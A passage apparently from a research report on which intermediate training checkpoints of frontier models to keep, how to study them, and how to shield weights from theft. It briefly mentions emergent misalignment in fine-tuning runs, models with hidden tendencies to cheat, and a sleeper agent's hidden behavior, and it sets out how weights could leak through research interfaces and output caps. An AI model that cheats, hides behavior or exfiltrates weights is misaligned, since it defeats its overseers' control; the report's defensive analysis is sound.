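Here n is the number of tasks and dᵢ is the difference between task i's positions in the two orders. If two models learn four tasks in the same order except that two adjacent tasks are swapped, the sum is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. The average ρ for 45 pairs of models from four families was 0.81. Models usually learned copying first, then simple changes to words, then translation, and finally harder tasks such as multi-step arithmetic.

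The order was less similar when the models were very different in size. The lowest correlation, 0.64, was between the smallest model, Pythia-410M, and the largest, OLMo-2 13B. Within the OLMo-2 family, the 13B model had a correlation of 0.93 with the 7B model but only 0.72 with the 1B model. If the order changes this much between 1 and 13 billion parameters, it may change further in a model with hundreds of billions.

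The result also depends on how learning is defined. When Liu and colleagues counted a task as learned once a model reached 80% of its own best score, the average correlation fell to 0.50, and for one pair it was only 0.08. They suggest that a weak model may quickly reach 80% of a very poor best score. This is plausible, but the fixed threshold has a weakness too, because all the tasks a model never learns tie for last, so failing the same hard tasks counts as agreement between two models.

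Liu and colleagues had also predicted that a model would learn a combined task, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING", only after it had learned the parts. This was true in 54 of 76 cases. In 19 cases the model learned the combined task before one of its parts, and in 3 before both. Simple skills are therefore not a fully reliable warning of more complex ones.

### Differences between runs

A finding from one training run may depend on the random seed. In PolyPythias, van der Wal and colleagues (2025) retrained the five smallest Pythia models with nine new seeds each. According to Liu and colleagues, van der Wal's team found that the phases of learning were consistent across seeds and sizes. Michaelov and colleagues used the same runs and found that the curves for different seeds were almost indistinguishable after the first 10 steps. The one obvious outlier in their data was a late checkpoint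 from a GPT-2 run.

The largest PolyPythias model has only 410 million parameters, though, and broad phases may vary less between runs than particular behaviors do. In Schreiber and Goldstein's two runs of Qwen3-235B, for example, misalignment began at quite different steps. Nobody is likely to train a frontier model ten times to measure such differences, so small open models are practically the only source of evidence about them, however many checkpoints a frontier company keeps.

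### Why dates and thresholds transfer poorly

The time at which a skill appears in a model's answers depends partly on settings that have little to do with learning the skill. To score a possible next word, a model multiplies its internal state h by the numbers for that word in the readout, w. Between two checkpoints, the score changes by:

Δ(h · w) = Δh · w + h · Δw + Δh · Δw

The first term comes from a change in the internal state, the second from a change in the readout, and the third from both together. A skill can therefore appear late because the readout lags behind the internal state, even though the model already contains the necessary information.

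*Learning to Read Out* found that by step 512 of Pythia-6.9B's training, a simple classifier could tell almost perfectly from the model's internal state whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural, while the model's own choice between verb forms was still no better than chance. A separate experiment with the 31M models compared how much a classifier could read from the internal state about how common the next token was with how much the model's own predictions showed. The predictions had caught up by step 1,024 at the normal learning rate, but only by step 2,048 when the readout learned at a quarter of that rate. The final losses of all the runs were within 0.06 nats of each other.

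A frontier company may use a different learning rate for its readout, so the point in training when a skill appears in an open model is a poor guide to when it will appear in the company's own model. Because the readout affects when a skill shows up, a test on an early checkpoint can also miss something the model has already learned internally.

Another result from the same study held only partly in a second model family. In all three Pythia models tested, which have 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the readout reorganized between steps 512 and about 1,600, or 0.4 to 1.1% of the way through training. In OLMo-2 7B, the readout changed most at 1 to 3% of the main pretraining stage, but this change didn't clearly stand out from chance (p = 0.12). Most of the features in OLMo-2's readout emerged late, while nearly all of those in Pythia-6.9B persisted through most of training.

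Size thresholds are just as hard to transfer. Holmström and colleagues measured how far models use the same internal representations for different languages. In BLOOM-1.1B, the score on one measure jumped from 0.13 to 0.79 between steps 10,000 and 100,000. BLOOM-560M never made this jump, but a finished Qwen3 model with only 600 million parameters scored 0.92, so having about half a billion parameters doesn't by itself rule out a high score. SmolLM3 already scored 0.81 at its first available checkpoint, so we can't tell whether its score also rose suddenly.

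Holmström and colleagues warn that a change in the shape of the representations can register on this measure as sharing between languages. A second measure, which they consider more reliable, jumped at the same time in BLOOM-1.1B, so the change is probably real. The model size at which it happens seems to depend on the model family.

### What open suites leave out

The largest models in these comparisons have 12 or 13 billion parameters. The leading open-weight model described in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* has 2.8 trillion, more than 200 times as many. Michaelov and colleagues found the same phases across a more than 800-fold range of model sizes, so we can reasonably expect them in larger models too. That argument is much weaker for abilities that appear only near the top of that range or beyond it.

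An open suite can't show how an ability develops if none of its models has the ability. Liu and colleagues left out the smallest Pythia models because those models did poorly even on simple tasks. Researchers couldn't use models that weak to study how a skill like breaking into computer systems emerges, which is what OpenAI needed to know about Astra.

A single example can also suggest a difference between small and large models that may not exist. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues asked models to pick the three most different words from a list of ten. In one example, OLMo 3 became steadily more likely to pick the right three during training, while Pythia did not, and the researchers attribute this to OLMo 3's much larger training set. But over 16 lists, both models gave the ten best of the 120 possible combinations about a twelfth of the total probability, roughly what chance would give. One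 example is therefore not enough reason for a company to keep frontier checkpoints to study an ability.

Kimi K3 is also a mixture-of-experts model, so a router chooses which parts of the model, called "experts", process each token. Researchers may want to know when the experts specialize or when the router's choices become stable. None of the models in the first table has experts or a router. The Allen Institute has published checkpoints of OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, but it is hundreds of times smaller than Kimi K3.

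Post-training checkpoints are harder to replace, partly because post-training can produce structure that was missing throughout pretraining. BLOOM-560M's representations of different languages remained largely separate during pretraining, but Holmström and colleagues found that after instruction tuning (training to follow instructions), the model's highest score on the first measure rose from 0.21 to 0.84. Even a complete series of pretraining checkpoints would not have shown this change. The effect was much smaller in BLOOM-7.1B, so its size in a frontier model is hard to predict.

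Reinforcement learning is even harder to study on someone else's model, as the conflicting results on controlling chains of thought showed. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs might pull ahead by training directly on user feedback with reinforcement learning. Outsiders couldn't reproduce that training without the users' data.

The most basic obstacle is that companies don't disclose their training data. Searching the Pile can't show which document led a company's model to give a harmful answer. For general questions, though, open suites have an advantage because their data is public. Michaelov and colleagues could exclude every test sentence that appeared in the training data of any model they used, which outsiders can't do with a closed model.

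### What strong open-weight models can add

The best open-weight models are far more capable than the models in these suites. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models on December 3, 2026. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months on its index, which combines many benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, so public benchmarks may understate the gap.

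Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 shows why a small gap in ability doesn't solve the problem. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure after shaking up* (2026) lists the model's weights, a technical report and parts of the software for training and running it, but no intermediate checkpoints or training data. A news report isn't a full inventory, and later models such as K3.1 Pro may differ, so it is worth checking a model's download page.

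A strong, finished open-weight model can still replace some frontier checkpoints, because researchers with enough computing power can fine-tune it on data they choose and save checkpoints as often as they like. Schreiber and Goldstein did this with DeepSeek-V3.1 and needed no checkpoints from DeepSeek's own training.

This approach works well for general questions about fine-tuning, such as whether a certain kind of bad data makes models dishonest. It is less useful for studying very long reinforcement-learning runs, which few outside groups can afford. It also can't reveal what happened before the developer published the weights. If a new model already has a hidden tendency to cheat, for example, further training won't show when that tendency arose.

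### A test for choosing between open and frontier checkpoints

Before asking for frontier checkpoints, a researcher can work through these questions:

1. **Is the question about one particular model?** If an investigator wants to know when a company's model acquired a flaw, or what a mistake in its training did, the answer has to come from that model's own checkpoints.
2. **Does any open model show the effect?** If none has the ability or the component in question, an open suite can't show how it develops. If a finished open-weight model has it and the question is about fine-tuning, researchers can make their own checkpoints.
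3. **Has the finding held in at least two families with different data and sizes?** If it has, open suites are enough for general research. If it hasn't, or if a safety decision about a frontier model depends on it, the finding needs confirmation on frontier checkpoints.

Confirming a finding usually takes far fewer checkpoints than making it. To confirm that a frontier model learned skill A before skill B, researchers need only one checkpoint at which it could do A but not B. To confirm that a quantity rose and then fell, they need three. They can learn what to measure from an open suite, but timing varies so much between models that the company may have to run a few tests that take little compute during training to decide when to save checkpoints.

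| Question | What open suites can do | Frontier checkpoints needed |
|---|---|---|
| Do models follow word frequency before they use more context? | Answer it | None |
| How much does pretraining vary between random seeds? | Answer it for small models | None, since one run can't show variation |
| In what order do models learn basic skills? | Answer it up to about 13B | One between each pair of skills that matters |
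| Do a very large model's representations expand and then contract? | Show the pattern in smaller models | At least three |
| Does reinforcement learning make a model's reasoning harder to monitor? | Show that it can go either way | One before and one after |
| When do the experts in a very large model specialize? | Suggest what to look for, with OLMoE | Several |
| When did this model acquire a dangerous skill? | Nothing | Those on either side of the change |
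| Which documents taught this model a behavior? | Help to test the method | One to several, with the data |

Open suites are best at replacing checkpoints from early pretraining, which are of little use to a thief, and worst at replacing those from late pretraining and post-training, which a thief would value most. A company that uses open suites wherever it can will therefore need far fewer of its own checkpoints, but those will include some whose theft would be most dangerous.

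## Choosing which checkpoints to keep

Once a company has sent every question it can to open suites and small models, it is left with a short list that only its own checkpoints can answer. It should turn that list into a plan before a large run starts, because nobody can save a state that the run has already passed. The plan takes five steps:

1. List the research and evaluation questions, each with the name of someone who intends to work on it.
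2. Mark the questions that need this model's own weights and drop the rest.
3. For each marked question, decide how many checkpoints it needs and from which part of training.
4. Decide what to measure during training, so that some checkpoints can go as soon as the measurements exist.
5. Give each checkpoint a date on which someone decides whether to delete it.

The plan seldom requires extra saves, because the recovery system usually makes far more checkpoints than researchers want. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes an open model with 375 billion parameters that was saved every 250 steps. Over the 210,000 steps of its first phase, that comes to 840 checkpoints, or 630 TB of 16-bit weights. Researchers mainly have to choose which of these to keep. Extra saves also slow the run. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a reinforcement-learning step that took 965 seconds instead of about 735 when a save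 happened during it, and network storage that accepted only about 50 megabytes a second. At that speed, a 2 TB checkpoint would take 11 hours to write.

### Four spacing rules

The simplest rule is to keep checkpoints at even intervals. This works well for studying the middle and end of a run, where nobody knows in advance when something will change, but poorly for studying the beginning. If a company keeps 12 evenly spaced checkpoints, the first comes 8% of the way through, long after induction heads and basic grammar have probably formed.

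With logarithmic spacing, each checkpoint comes at a fixed multiple of the previous step number, as in steps 1, 2, 4 and 8. Doubling covers a run of 600,000 steps with 20 checkpoints. A course guide from Bau Lab recommends 8 to 15 checkpoints spaced roughly this way for a student project. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), a study of how character traits emerge inside models, used 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, spaced more closely early in training because the traits seemed most likely to emerge then. Ten of the 17 come from before 210 billion tokens. The first public checkpoint of a second model, Apertus-8B, is at 210 billion tokens, so the study could not cover that model's earlier training.

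Logarithmic spacing has the opposite weakness. If the step number doubles from one checkpoint to the next, the last gap can cover half the run. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues therefore added checkpoints near the end. In OLMo 3's first stage, they roughly doubled the step number between checkpoints up to step 1,024,000, then took one every 100,000 steps, and then one every 1,000 steps just before the stage ended at step 1,413,814.

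Each boundary between training stages needs a checkpoint on both sides. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) studies models that gain layers during training. In addition to evenly spaced checkpoints, it uses one from just before each growth step and one from just after, before the enlarged model has trained further. This separates the effect of adding layers from the effect of the training that follows.

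In large runs, several things often change at once between phases. K2-Horizon's developers changed the data mixture between its two training phases, discarded the optimizer state, and raised the learning rate again from near zero over 1,000 steps. Checkpoints from before and after would show the combined effect of these changes but not the effect of each. The step counter also restarted at one, so a file labeled only "step 5,000" could come from either phase.

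The last rule is to keep a checkpoint when a measured quantity jumps. *Crosscoding Through Time* selected checkpoints this way after training ended. It tracked accuracy on subject–verb agreement and the similarity of activations between checkpoints, then chose four checkpoints per model around the big changes. For Pythia-1B, these were at 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens.

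During a live run, a trigger fires only after a measured quantity jumps, so the company also needs a checkpoint from before the jump. The recovery system can supply one if it keeps its recent saves long enough. If a score usually moves by less than 2 points between tests and then rises by 8, the engineers can mark the saves just before and after the rise for keeping and let the rest expire. A trigger keeps the fewest checkpoints of any rule, but it works only for quantities that someone thought to measure.

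Some uses work even with widely spaced checkpoints. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) averaged the weights of four recent checkpoints to get a more stable model, and found that spacing them five times as far apart changed the result only slightly.

### What 20 checkpoints can miss

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, used two checkpoint schedules side by side to study how Pythia models learn to distinguish the senses of a word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". At each checkpoint, they measured how much the model's representations of the word differed between paired sentences, and how well those differences matched people's judgments. They then looked for attention heads that attended more to words like "marinated" as performance improved, and disabled those heads by zeroing the weights that direct their attention.

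They tested all 154 checkpoints of the 14-million-parameter model and 20 of the 410-million-parameter model. Both sets of checkpoints capture the sharp shifts in performance at steps 1,000 and 2,000, because the schedules are identical up to step 2,000. The 134 extra checkpoints all come later. The largest changes in attention happened between steps 1,000 and 2,000, where Pythia has no checkpoints, so even the full series cannot show how those changes unfolded.

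After step 2,000, the full schedule has 141 checkpoints and the short one has 7. In the 14M model, performance dipped somewhere between steps 5,000 and 50,000. The full schedule has 44 checkpoints strictly inside that range, while the short one has only two, at steps 10,000 and 25,000. With two points, a researcher could easily take the dip for noise, and couldn't say when it began or ended. (The dip is less pronounced if one follows the best layer at each step instead of a single fixed layer.)

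The 14M model's heads also changed roles. Disabling one head hurt performance mainly early in training, while disabling another hurt it mainly later, a pattern Rivière and Trott call "passing the baton". In the 410M model, the last two of the 20 checkpoints are 43,000 steps apart, or 30% of the run. If one head took over from another and then lost the role within that gap, the checkpoints would not show it.

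The sampling was also densest for the 14M model, whose late checkpoints mattered least. That model was already close to its final performance by step 2,000, whereas larger models kept improving. Sampling it densely was reasonable for developing a method, since a tiny model is easy to test 154 times, but a company should keep late checkpoints from whichever model is still changing.

Rivière and Trott repeated the analysis on nine other random seeds of the 14M model and found similar timing. But the most attentive head was in layer 3 in about half of them and in layer 4 in the others, a difference that more checkpoints from one run would not have shown.

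### What to measure while training runs

The company can delete a checkpoint sooner if it has already measured what researchers want to know. The first things to save are evaluation scores and the model's full answers. Researchers can also train probes, which are simple classifiers that test whether a model's activations contain a given piece of information. The Bau Lab guide suggests tracking probe accuracy, attention patterns, and the effect of disabling particular components. These results take almost no space, but someone has to choose the probes and components before the company deletes the checkpoint.

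Statistics about weights and gradients are even easier to collect. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained an open 1.6-billion-parameter model and logged the overall size of its weight matrices every 100 steps. The logs show that the weights directing attention stopped growing at around 120 to 180 billion tokens, and that the input embeddings (the numbers that represent each token) essentially stopped changing after about 250 billion. The gradient log also shows the only two steps, 1,782 and 43,737, at which a safeguard against sudden spikes activated.

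Such logs are better for finding out when something happened than why. In *OpGuard*, a paper on a tool for debugging large training runs, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues explain that loss and gradient sizes are noisy summaries of millions of operations and offer little guidance on why two runs diverge.

Activations on a fixed set of texts are more flexible, because researchers can analyze them again later. Li and colleagues, for example, calculated effective rank from one activation for each of about 15,000 texts. Suppose a large model represents each token with 16,000 numbers of 2 bytes. The same record would then take:

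15,000 × 16,000 × 2 bytes = 480 megabytes

This is less than a four-thousandth of a 2 TB checkpoint, so a company could save it hundreds of times during a run. But it couldn't save the activations at every layer and position, because with 500 tokens per text and 100 layers they would take up 24 TB, twelve times as much as the checkpoint itself. The company therefore has to choose layers and positions in advance. It should also keep the texts out of the training data, or the activations may change simply because the model has memorized the texts.

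With only stored activations, researchers can compute new statistics and train new probes, but they can't disable a head, try a new prompt or fine-tune the model. They also can't use a method invented later if it needs something nobody recorded. For example, *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) applied crosscoders, a newer method, to Pythia models from 2023. That study would have been impossible if EleutherAI had kept only the test scores that seemed interesting in 2023.

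### Recording every step

One response to this problem is to record everything. *Training Process Transparency through Gradient Interpretability*, an experiment from a training program for AI safety researchers, did this for toy language models with three layers and 12.2 million parameters. The researchers stored how much each training example changed each weight, except the embeddings. They then picked the largest changes to each neuron, looked for words that were unusually common in the examples that caused those changes, and switched the neuron off to see whether the model's predictions of those words changed.

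This sometimes worked well. Examples containing "war" had sharply changed the weights of one neuron. When the researchers switched it off, the prediction flipped in 56% of the 232 cases where the model predicted "war" before or after. They had not been able to find this neuron from activations alone. Across the whole model, however, they linked only 23 neurons, about 2% of those in the feed-forward layers, to specific words. They found nothing usable for attention heads and almost nothing in the early layers.

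The record took 882 GB, about 18,000 times as much as the model's own weights in a 32-bit format. For a model the size of GPT-3, the researchers estimated:

175 billion weights × 700 million examples × 4 bytes = 490 exabytes

They considered this affordable for a large lab, at least with compression, but that is hard to agree with, since the same space would hold 245 million checkpoints of 2 TB. The record also wouldn't be a safe substitute for weights, because anyone who has the starting weights and every later change can add them up to get the model at any step. The experiment better supports recording a few well-chosen summaries of the gradients than recording every gradient.

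### Re-creating a state by replaying training

A company can also delete a checkpoint and recreate it by retraining if someone needs it. *Dynamic Influence Tracker* (2025) proposes keeping checkpoints at regular intervals, along with the learning rates and a list of which examples were in each batch, and using these to rebuild the checkpoints in between. If the run used Adam, the company also needs the optimizer state for each checkpoint it retrains from.

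Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, went further with one-layer models that learn a simple kind of arithmetic. Truong first trained the models without saving checkpoints, logging only the loss, accuracy, weight size and a hash of the model every 100 steps. After using these logs to choose the interesting steps, Truong retrained each model from its seed, saved the weights at those steps and checked that the hashes matched those from the first run. This avoids the main weakness of triggers, because the researcher chooses which checkpoints to keep after seeing the whole run.

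For a large model, starting from the beginning would cost as much as the original run. If a run costs C and the company keeps n evenly spaced checkpoints with their optimizer state, the cost of reaching a random point is on average:

replay cost ≈ C ÷ 2n

If a run costs $100 million and has 12 such checkpoints, a replay costs about $4 million on average and about $8 million at worst. That could be worth paying for an important investigation, but not to satisfy curiosity. Each full training state of a trillion-parameter model takes 14 TB, so the 12 checkpoints would also take 168 TB of storage.

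The replay may not produce the same model, either. Computers round after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and processors working in parallel don't always add numbers in the same order. *DASH* (2026) found that ordinary attention software produced gradients that differed by about 0.0001 between identical calculations. Setting the same random seed doesn't prevent this. In the post-training runs for *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), the seed fixed the order of the data but not the order of these sums, so repeated runs were not identical.

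Such tiny differences can grow. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) changed the weights of a 77-million-parameter model by a relative amount of 0.00001 at step 2,000 and continued training on the same data. After 200 steps, the model's top prediction had changed in 35.7% of cases, and only 0.8% of the texts it generated were the same as before, yet the loss on new text was nearly unchanged. Changes to the optimizer state had similarly large effects. Engineers therefore can't confirm a replay by comparing loss curves and need to compare hashes, or at least individual predictions.

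The effect depends a lot on the starting point. When the change came at step 2,000, about 27% of top predictions differed 1,000 steps later, but when it came at step 4,000, no more than 1.5% did. In a continuation of OLMo-1B, only 2.3% differed after 200 steps. Real replays also pick up new rounding differences at every step, which this experiment deliberately excluded. An inexact replay is probably good enough for dating a broad phase of learning, but it is much less suitable for finding out when a model acquired a particular flaw.

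Training can be replayed exactly, but how much this slows it down depends on how many kinds of hardware must give identical results. Donaghy and colleagues fixed the order of every calculation so that anyone can repeat a step of OPEN-1B's training on a different kind of processor and get identical bits. Their training ran about five times slower than a well-optimized version. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes deterministic training software for a large model "with minimal performance overhead". The overhead is lower because a company replaying its own run needs identical results only on its own machines.

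New GPUs or software versions can change the results of replay, so a company that relies on it should decide which states it wants before retiring the hardware. For reinforcement learning, the company must also be able to reproduce or store the text that the model generated during training. DeepSeek's software helps reproduce this text, because it gives the same output for a token wherever that token falls in a batch.

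### A plan for a trillion-parameter model

Suppose a model with a trillion parameters is pretrained on 20 trillion tokens, then goes through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Each checkpoint of its 16-bit weights takes up 2 TB.

The first plan stretches Pythia's schedule over the whole of pretraining, with checkpoints closely spaced up to step 512 and evenly spaced after that. Its 154 checkpoints take 308 TB. At K2-Horizon's rate of about 34 million tokens per step, step 512 comes at 17 billion tokens and the first evenly spaced checkpoint at 140 billion. That is an eightfold gap, compared with only a doubling in Pythia, from step 512 to step 1,000, so a company that uses this schedule should add checkpoints in between.

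The second plan keeps 12 checkpoints and takes 24 TB:

- four from pretraining, at 1, 4, 16 and 64% of the tokens
- one from the end of pretraining
- three from the start, middle and end of reinforcement learning
- four held in reserve for the states on either side of two unexpected jumps

| Question | With 154 checkpoints | With 12 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| When did induction heads form? | Roughly, if they form as early as in small models | Can't tell, since the first checkpoint is at 200 billion tokens |
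| Did a quantity rise and then fall in pretraining? | Yes or no, with details | Yes or no, if the change was slow |
| When did a skill appear in pretraining? | To within 0.7% of pretraining after the early gap | Only roughly, unless a score triggered a save |
| What did reinforcement learning change? | Can't separate it from fine-tuning | Can compare before, during and after |
| Which documents taught the model a fact? | A checkpoint near most documents | Needs replay for a close look |

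The smaller plan is better for most of the questions that only the company can answer, and open suites can cover much of what that plan misses. The company could make replay possible by adding the optimizer state to three of the 12 checkpoints, which would bring the total to 60 TB.

The number of versions in one store hardly affects the chance of a breach, so the smaller plan is not 13 times safer. Its three reinforcement-learning checkpoints are also worth more to a thief than anything in the larger plan. The company gains more by guarding those three well than by deleting a hundred early ones.

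Compression doesn't change this. *ULPack* (2026) losslessly stores each checkpoint as its difference from an earlier one. On Pythia-70M, this reduced files to between 84% and 52% of their size, with the best results late in training. If a trillion-parameter model behaved the same way, the 308 TB would shrink to between 160 and 257 TB. But a thief would also have less to copy, and the company couldn't delete a checkpoint without first making sure that no later one depended on it.

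Researchers can often tell that a plan was too sparse:

- A score recorded throughout training covers most of its total rise between two neighboring checkpoints.
- Two changes fall in the same gap, so nobody can say which came first.
- A peak or dip depends on a single checkpoint.
- The conclusion changes when they leave out every second checkpoint and repeat the analysis.

If these signs appear during training, the company can still keep more checkpoints. Afterward, it can only replay.

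A bad file is also a bigger loss when the plan keeps few checkpoints. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) excluded some results because one of the 154 checkpoints of Pythia's 1B model, at step 116,000, was wrong. In a plan with only 12, the bad file might be the only one from before reinforcement learning. Before the recovery system deletes its own copy, someone should load the archived checkpoint and confirm that it gives the scores recorded during training.

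### Review dates and permanent promises

Each checkpoint's review date should depend on why it was kept, so snapshots from routine safety tests come up for review first and those from the ends of stages last. Shortly before replacing the training hardware is a good time to review states that the company might want to replay or compare. The company also needs a default for missed reviews, and it is safer to plan on deletion but require a named person to confirm it. Automatic deletion could destroy something irreplaceable because of a missed email, while keeping everything would let the archive grow until no one remembers what is in it.

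In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models, and of all models deployed for significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons include research on past models, users' attachment to them and, more speculatively, the models' welfare. Anthropic repeated the promise in the January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, with an exception for extreme cases such as a legal requirement to delete the weights.

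The commitment does not mention intermediate checkpoints. It covers one only if Anthropic released it or used it significantly within the company, so Anthropic could delete every other checkpoint from a run and still keep its promise. Researchers could then study the finished model for decades, but not how it developed during training. However, a company that makes such a promise has to maintain a secure store for as long as the company exists, and it could keep a few checkpoints from the ends of training stages there without opening a second store.

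## Access for a company's own researchers

Researchers can study a checkpoint without being able to copy it if the weights stay on machines the company controls and only results come out. But anyone who can run arbitrary code on the weights can write code that outputs them. From SL3 up, RAND therefore bars even authorized employees from reading the weights directly and requires them to work through an interface that makes copying hard. It recommends three such interfaces: a set of reviewed functions, a server with an output cap, and an isolated network.

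### Three ways to use weights without copying them

With reviewed functions, researchers can run only code that the security team has certified as difficult to abuse. The simplest function takes in text and returns the model's next token or its scores for the possible tokens. For reinforcement learning and other fine-tuning, RAND suggests two functions. One takes in embeddings (the numbers that represent the input) and returns the final layer's output. The other takes in gradients for the final layer and returns gradients for the inputs.

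The reviewers have to check whether a function could leak the weights over many calls, as well as whether it copies them outright. RAND gives two examples of functions that would leak them this way. One reads a single weight by its position, so a script can call it repeatedly until it has them all. The other runs the model with any loss function the researcher supplies and returns the loss. The researcher could define the "loss" as the value of one weight, then do the same for every other weight.

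An output cap lets researchers run any code on a server that holds the weights but limits how much data can leave, for example to less than 1% of the size of the weights per year. RAND's example server has one connection for uploading code and data and another that returns results at no more than 400 kilobytes (KB) an hour. The server doesn't limit uploads, so researchers can bring large test sets and tools they have built elsewhere.

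On an isolated network, researchers can run any code and look at as much output as they want, but only in a sealed room. The computers have no outside connections, and guards stop electronic devices from entering or leaving. The security relies on people being unable to carry much information out in their heads or on paper. RAND considers this approach promising for the most flexible work, though it costs more and is hard to scale.

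RAND doesn't assign particular kinds of research to these interfaces, but the size of the results suggests a division like this:

| Research on checkpoints | Suitable interface | What has to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Running a benchmark on each checkpoint | Reviewed functions | Answers and scores |
| Measuring effective rank over a run | Reviewed functions | One number per checkpoint |
| Tracing a behavior to training examples | Reviewed functions | One number per pair of examples |
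| Disabling attention heads | Output cap | Changes in accuracy |
| Training a sparse autoencoder or crosscoder | Output cap or isolated network | Example texts for selected features |
| Developing a new method | Isolated network | Notes, and code for review |

Many measurements from checkpoint research would fit the strictest interface, because the company could write each one as a function, review it once and run it on every checkpoint. Interpretability research is harder to fit, since RAND's two fine-tuning functions expose only the model's inputs and outputs, and interpretability researchers mostly want to see and change what happens in between.

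RAND also says that many existing workflows, including popular software for interpretability research, satisfy none of the three alternatives because they give the researcher full access to the weights. One example is TransformerLens, which *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes as designed for experiments on computers that the researcher controls. Researchers could still run these tools on a capped server or in a sealed room, so the main problem is where the software runs. But RAND also wants code that touches the weights to use as little outside software as possible. At SL4, it expects popular machine-learning platforms to fail a strict review because they depend on so many other packages.

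### Checking RAND's figures for the output cap

RAND's example figures don't all fit together, so a company shouldn't copy them without checking. At 400 KB an hour, the server can send out:

400,000 bytes × 8 bits ÷ 3,600 seconds ≈ 890 bits per second

RAND describes this as about 100 bits per second, but the correct figure is about nine times higher. The error doesn't matter here, because 400 KB an hour adds up to 3.5 gigabytes (GB) over a year, or 0.35% of a 1-terabyte (TB) model, which is well within the 1% limit.

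The monthly quota is a bigger problem. RAND suggests that each approved researcher could receive 1 GB of output a month, with a hard limit on the number of accounts, for example 50. Together, these accounts could remove:

50 accounts × 1 GB × 12 months = 600 GB per year

At 12 GB a year each, the 50 researchers' accounts would total 600 GB a year, or 60% of a 1 TB model. The 1% limit allows the whole company 10 GB a year, so a single researcher would exceed it. Staying within the limit would leave each account about 17 megabytes (MB) a month.

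RAND defends the quota by arguing that a theft would take too long to be practical or useful. This is true for a thief with only one account, who would need more than eight years to remove the weights if their effective size is 100 GB, a tenth of their actual size. But an attacker who took over the system that manages the accounts could use all 50 and finish in two months. Personal quotas are useful for sharing bandwidth, but the protection has to come from a cap on the server's total output.

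RAND makes the cap stricter at SL4. It covers every continuous connection out of the protected set-up, and hardware such as cables with limited bandwidth enforces it, so an intruder who controls the server's software can't raise the limit. RAND gives 5% of the size of the weights per year as an example, but says that setting the threshold accurately will take more research.

### Why the size of the archive is the wrong basis

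How well a percentage cap protects against theft depends on the size it is a percentage of. A thief will probably settle for one good compressed checkpoint, which could be as small as 125 GB for the trillion-parameter model discussed earlier. The table shows how long a thief would need to remove 125 GB under a 1% cap, depending on what the company takes 1% of.

| Basis for the cap | 1% per year | Time to remove 125 GB |
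|---|---|---|
| Archive of 154 checkpoints, 308 TB | 3.08 TB | 15 days |
| Archive of 12 checkpoints, 24 TB | 240 GB | 6 months |
| One checkpoint with optimizer state, 14 TB | 140 GB | 11 months |
| One checkpoint in a 16-bit format, 2 TB | 20 GB | 6 years |
| The same checkpoint in compressed form, 125 GB | 1.25 GB | 100 years |

If a company sets its cap at 1% of its whole archive, every checkpoint it adds raises the cap and makes the best checkpoint easier to steal. It should instead base the cap on the smallest model in the archive worth stealing, which may not be a version of the large model. For example, a capable 20-billion-parameter model stored on the same server takes up 10 GB at 4 bits per weight, so a cap of 20 GB a year would let a thief copy it out in six months. The company should either move that model elsewhere or set the cap to protect it. An early checkpoint that can do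 almost nothing doesn't affect the cap, whatever its size.

It may be easier to decide how long a theft should take and work backward:

yearly cap = smallest useful size ÷ years a theft should take

At a cap of 1% a year, copying out the full weights would take 100 years. That is far longer than a model stays valuable, but the extra time leaves room for better compression in the future. A company that accepted 20 years could allow 6.25 GB a year, or about 710 KB an hour.

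The cap also has to cover all copies of a checkpoint together. RAND allows several protected set-ups at SL4, each with its own copy. If ten of them each let out 5% of the weights a year, a thief with access to all ten could take a different part from each and have half the weights within a year. Extra versions don't cause this problem as long as they are behind the same cap.

### An interpretability project behind a cap

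Suppose researchers want to train a sparse autoencoder on one layer of a large model. The layer represents each token with 16,384 numbers of 2 bytes each, and the researchers record its activations on a billion tokens:

1,000,000,000 × 16,384 × 2 bytes ≈ 33 TB

The autoencoder learns a dictionary of a million features. Each feature needs one set of 16,384 numbers to detect it and another to reconstruct the activation from it:

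1,000,000 × 16,384 × 2 × 2 bytes ≈ 65 GB

With a cap of 20 GB a year, exporting the activations would take more than 1,600 years and exporting the dictionary more than three. At 1.25 GB a year, exporting the dictionary would take 52 years. The researchers therefore have to train the dictionary inside and keep it there. They can discard each batch of activations after training on it, so they don't have to store all 33 TB.

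Making an exception for the dictionary would be a mistake. It can't run as a model, but reviewers can't easily tell whether 65 GB of numbers describe features or are stolen weights, and a file of that size could hold about half of the compressed model. Activations are sensitive because they can be used to recover weights. Much of a model consists of layers that multiply their input by a matrix of weights, and someone with enough inputs and outputs of such a layer can solve for the matrix.

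The findings themselves are much smaller. Researchers usually interpret a feature by reading passages that activate it strongly. Twenty passages of 100 tokens take up about 8 KB, so a server limited to 400 KB an hour could release the passages for 50 features every hour. Bricken and colleagues' search for a sleeper agent's hidden behavior produced 169 candidate features, whose passages would take about three and a half hours to release. In the same time, the server could release only about 43 raw activations, at 33 KB each.

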